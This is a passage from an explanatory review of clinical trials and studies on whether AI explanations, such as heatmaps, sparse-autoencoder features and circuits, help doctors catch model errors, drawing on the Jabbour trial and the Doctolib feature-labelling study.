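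A trial that tests explanations only on cases where the model is right will miss any harm they do when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients. Without explanations, a doctor reaches the right diagnosis in 90% of the cases where the model is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so her overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. A persuasive explanation makes her follow the model more often, and the figures become 98% and 25%. Her overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 25% = 83.4%, but she now gets only half as many diagnoses right when the model is wrong. The trial would record only the improvement from 90% to 98%.

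Comparing explained AI advice with no advice can also make explanations seem more useful than they are, because the benefit may come from the prediction alone. In a study described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with both predictions and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and to 88.5% when the heatmaps were added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and some of it might have come from seeing the scans again.

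The review judged only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, to have a low risk of bias. One of these randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did better than the other two, LIME and an older heatmap method, on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial that best tests whether an explanation can warn clinicians of an error. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

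Each participant first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw a standard model's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for three others. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned about half the participants to see heatmap-style explanations as well. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
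|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and the explanations did not prevent that harm. With explanations, clinicians did 2.3 points better on the biased predictions, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, though even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the harm. Narrowing the margin of error from about 5 points to 2.3 would take roughly 4.6 times as many clinicians, or about 2,100.

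The explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So the trial shows that an explanation can reveal a fault in a model without helping the people who see it.

One possible reason is that the ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a heatmap that highlights bone may look much like one that highlights diseased lung. A busy doctor might then assume the model had found pneumonia. An internal feature correctly labelled "low bone density" would remove the ambiguity. This is perhaps the best reason to think internal features could help clinicians where heatmaps have failed, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test it.

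Other evidence suggests that explanations can make things worse. The prescribing study cites an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, where explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. In August 2026, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* reported on a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople. The study found that adding explanations to AI recommendations might do more harm than good in some situations, and the article suggests that people may find explanations too persuasive.

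### Can doctors recognise internal features?

A doctor can use an internal feature only if she can predict from its label when the feature will be active. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested this at Doctolib, a French health technology company. They studied a search system that finds medical documents relevant to a question, not a diagnostic model. The system turns each question and document into a row of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites that row using 64 active features out of 3,072. A language model labelled each feature using the texts that activated it most and some that did not.

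Five medical experts then read the descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage of text, and rated how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. The features were active on half the passages. The averaged ratings were right for 27 of the 30, with three misses and no false alarms, and their correlation with the correct answers was 0.81.

This is encouraging but close to a best case. Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 features at random from the 60, out of more than 2,000, that scored highest on an automatic test of interpretability. When a language model made the same kind of prediction for the whole set, the average correlation was only 0.44. It was between 0.23 and 0.33 on five collections of documents that the researchers had not used to train the autoencoder or label its features. These figures aren't directly comparable with the experts' 0.81, because the judges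 and the features were different, but they suggest that many labels are much less informative than the ones the experts saw.

Averaging five people's ratings also removes some individual mistakes, whereas a doctor would usually read an explanation alone. The experts were clinicians who work with Doctolib, and Bouchacourt and Brison acknowledge that the test was small. Results were less favourable in the medical-coding study by Wu and colleagues, where the two medical readers did only a little better with real features than with random ones.

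One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how labelled features might reveal a mistake. The question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, drugs related to vitamin A, and how often. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer, which recommended blood tests every three months, 23rd.

The system's ranking depends on how similar the features of the question and the passage are. If *q*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on the question and *d*ᵢ its strength on the passage, both rescaled to a standard overall size, then

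similarity = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

For the acne passage, four features contributed as follows:

| Feature | Strength on the question | Strength on the acne passage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.150 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.050 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The acne passage scored well because it repeated terms related to the question. The passage with the answer never used "laboratory" or "monitoring", so it scored zero on the laboratory and surveillance features. A doctor who saw the zero for infant health could quickly tell that the fourth-ranked passage was about the wrong patients. That would alert her to a specific error in a single result, in medical terms, which is much of what clinicians want from an explanation.

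However, Bouchacourt and Brison already knew which passage was right when they analysed this example, and they did not test whether doctors would notice the problem. The four features also account for only 53% of the acne passage's similarity to the question, so the table leaves out nearly half the reason for its ranking.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. When the system was asked how kidney stones affect quality of life, one feature that helped it choose the right passage was labeled "pandemic impact", although the question doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature may respond to the impact of health problems in general, but a doctor who saw its label would probably think the system had made a mistake.

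### Who names the features?

A language model wrote the labels in the Doctolib study, but medical software companies might prefer to have physicians write them. Metzger and colleagues point out that physicians may disagree. In their hypothetical example, a feature is active when a patient's notes mention chest pain, troponin and the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace. One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and another "unstable angina".

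The choice of label could mislead a doctor. Damaged heart muscle releases troponin into the blood, so a raised level helps distinguish a heart attack from unstable angina. A doctor who saw the label "unstable angina" might conclude that the model had disregarded her patient's raised troponin, when the feature only responds to notes that discuss these subjects. Metzger and colleagues present no data on how often physicians disagree like this, but they recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how well the reviewers agree. They would ask a senior physician to decide only when a feature remained ambiguous, and they want doctors to see where the reviewers disagreed.

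This work would be expensive. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one sparse autoencoder typically costs $1,000 to $4,000 in computing time, excluding physicians' pay. Each layer studied needs its own autoencoder, so covering a 40-layer model would cost $40,000 to $160,000. They suggest that hospitals share the cost, which would also bring in a wider range of medical opinion.

Metzger and colleagues see sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after it has given an answer, not for establishing that the answer is correct or safe. For example, if a model diagnoses acute heart failure and its features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart are active, the diagnosis is plausible but not confirmed. It would look better supported if features for a weak heartbeat on ultrasound and a raised level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, were also active. The doctor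 would still have to check that the patient has these findings.

Internal features are more useful for auditing than at the bedside, because an auditor has time to run experiments. If a model recommends an unsafe drug, an auditor could investigate whether it ignored an allergy in the patient's notes or relied on a false association from its training, and might also discover that it used the patient's race. The auditor could then test these explanations by changing the notes or suppressing the relevant feature.

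Metzger and colleagues also suggest that physicians might one day strengthen chosen features so that a model follows a guideline or their own preferences. This would be risky if physicians relied only on the features' labels. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group of neurons labelled "unsafe pill advice framing", Llama gave harmful advice twice as often.

### From a readable label to a circuit

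A doctor who understands every label in a circuit may still misunderstand the circuit. The Doctolib features show how the system compares a question with a document, but not how it got from the words of the question to the features. This makes the explanation more like a SHAP chart than a circuit, though it scores internal features instead of words. Metzger and colleagues suggest that autoencoders at several layers could help trace how medical features develop through a model, but they warn against treating the result as a faithful reconstruction of the model's reasoning.

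To follow an attribution graph, a doctor would also have to understand its connections and error nodes, and know that the graph doesn't show how the model computes attention. If clinicians sometimes need help with a SHAP chart, which has one number for each finding, they would probably need a lot of training to read a complete graph. A simplified diagram like the one for the preeclampsia case would be much easier to read, but someone else would have to decide what to leave out.

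No clinician in these trials was shown a circuit, so the trials offer only indirect evidence about circuits. Jabbour's results suggest that a heatmap can be too vague to alert a doctor to an error, and a circuit with the irrelevant sign labelled might do better. But clinicians accepted advice most readily when it came with an explanation in clinical language, which a simplified circuit diagram also uses. If the diagram has the same effect, doctors may follow the model more often whether or not it is right.

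Researchers could test this by repeating Jabbour's trial with one group of clinicians seeing only the model's predictions, a second seeing predictions with heatmaps, and a third seeing predictions with circuits. The model would have to be wrong for some patients, and the researchers would have to report the clinicians' accuracy separately for its right and wrong answers. They could also show a fourth group false circuits that look medically sensible, to see whether those clinicians followed the model as readily as the ones shown real circuits.
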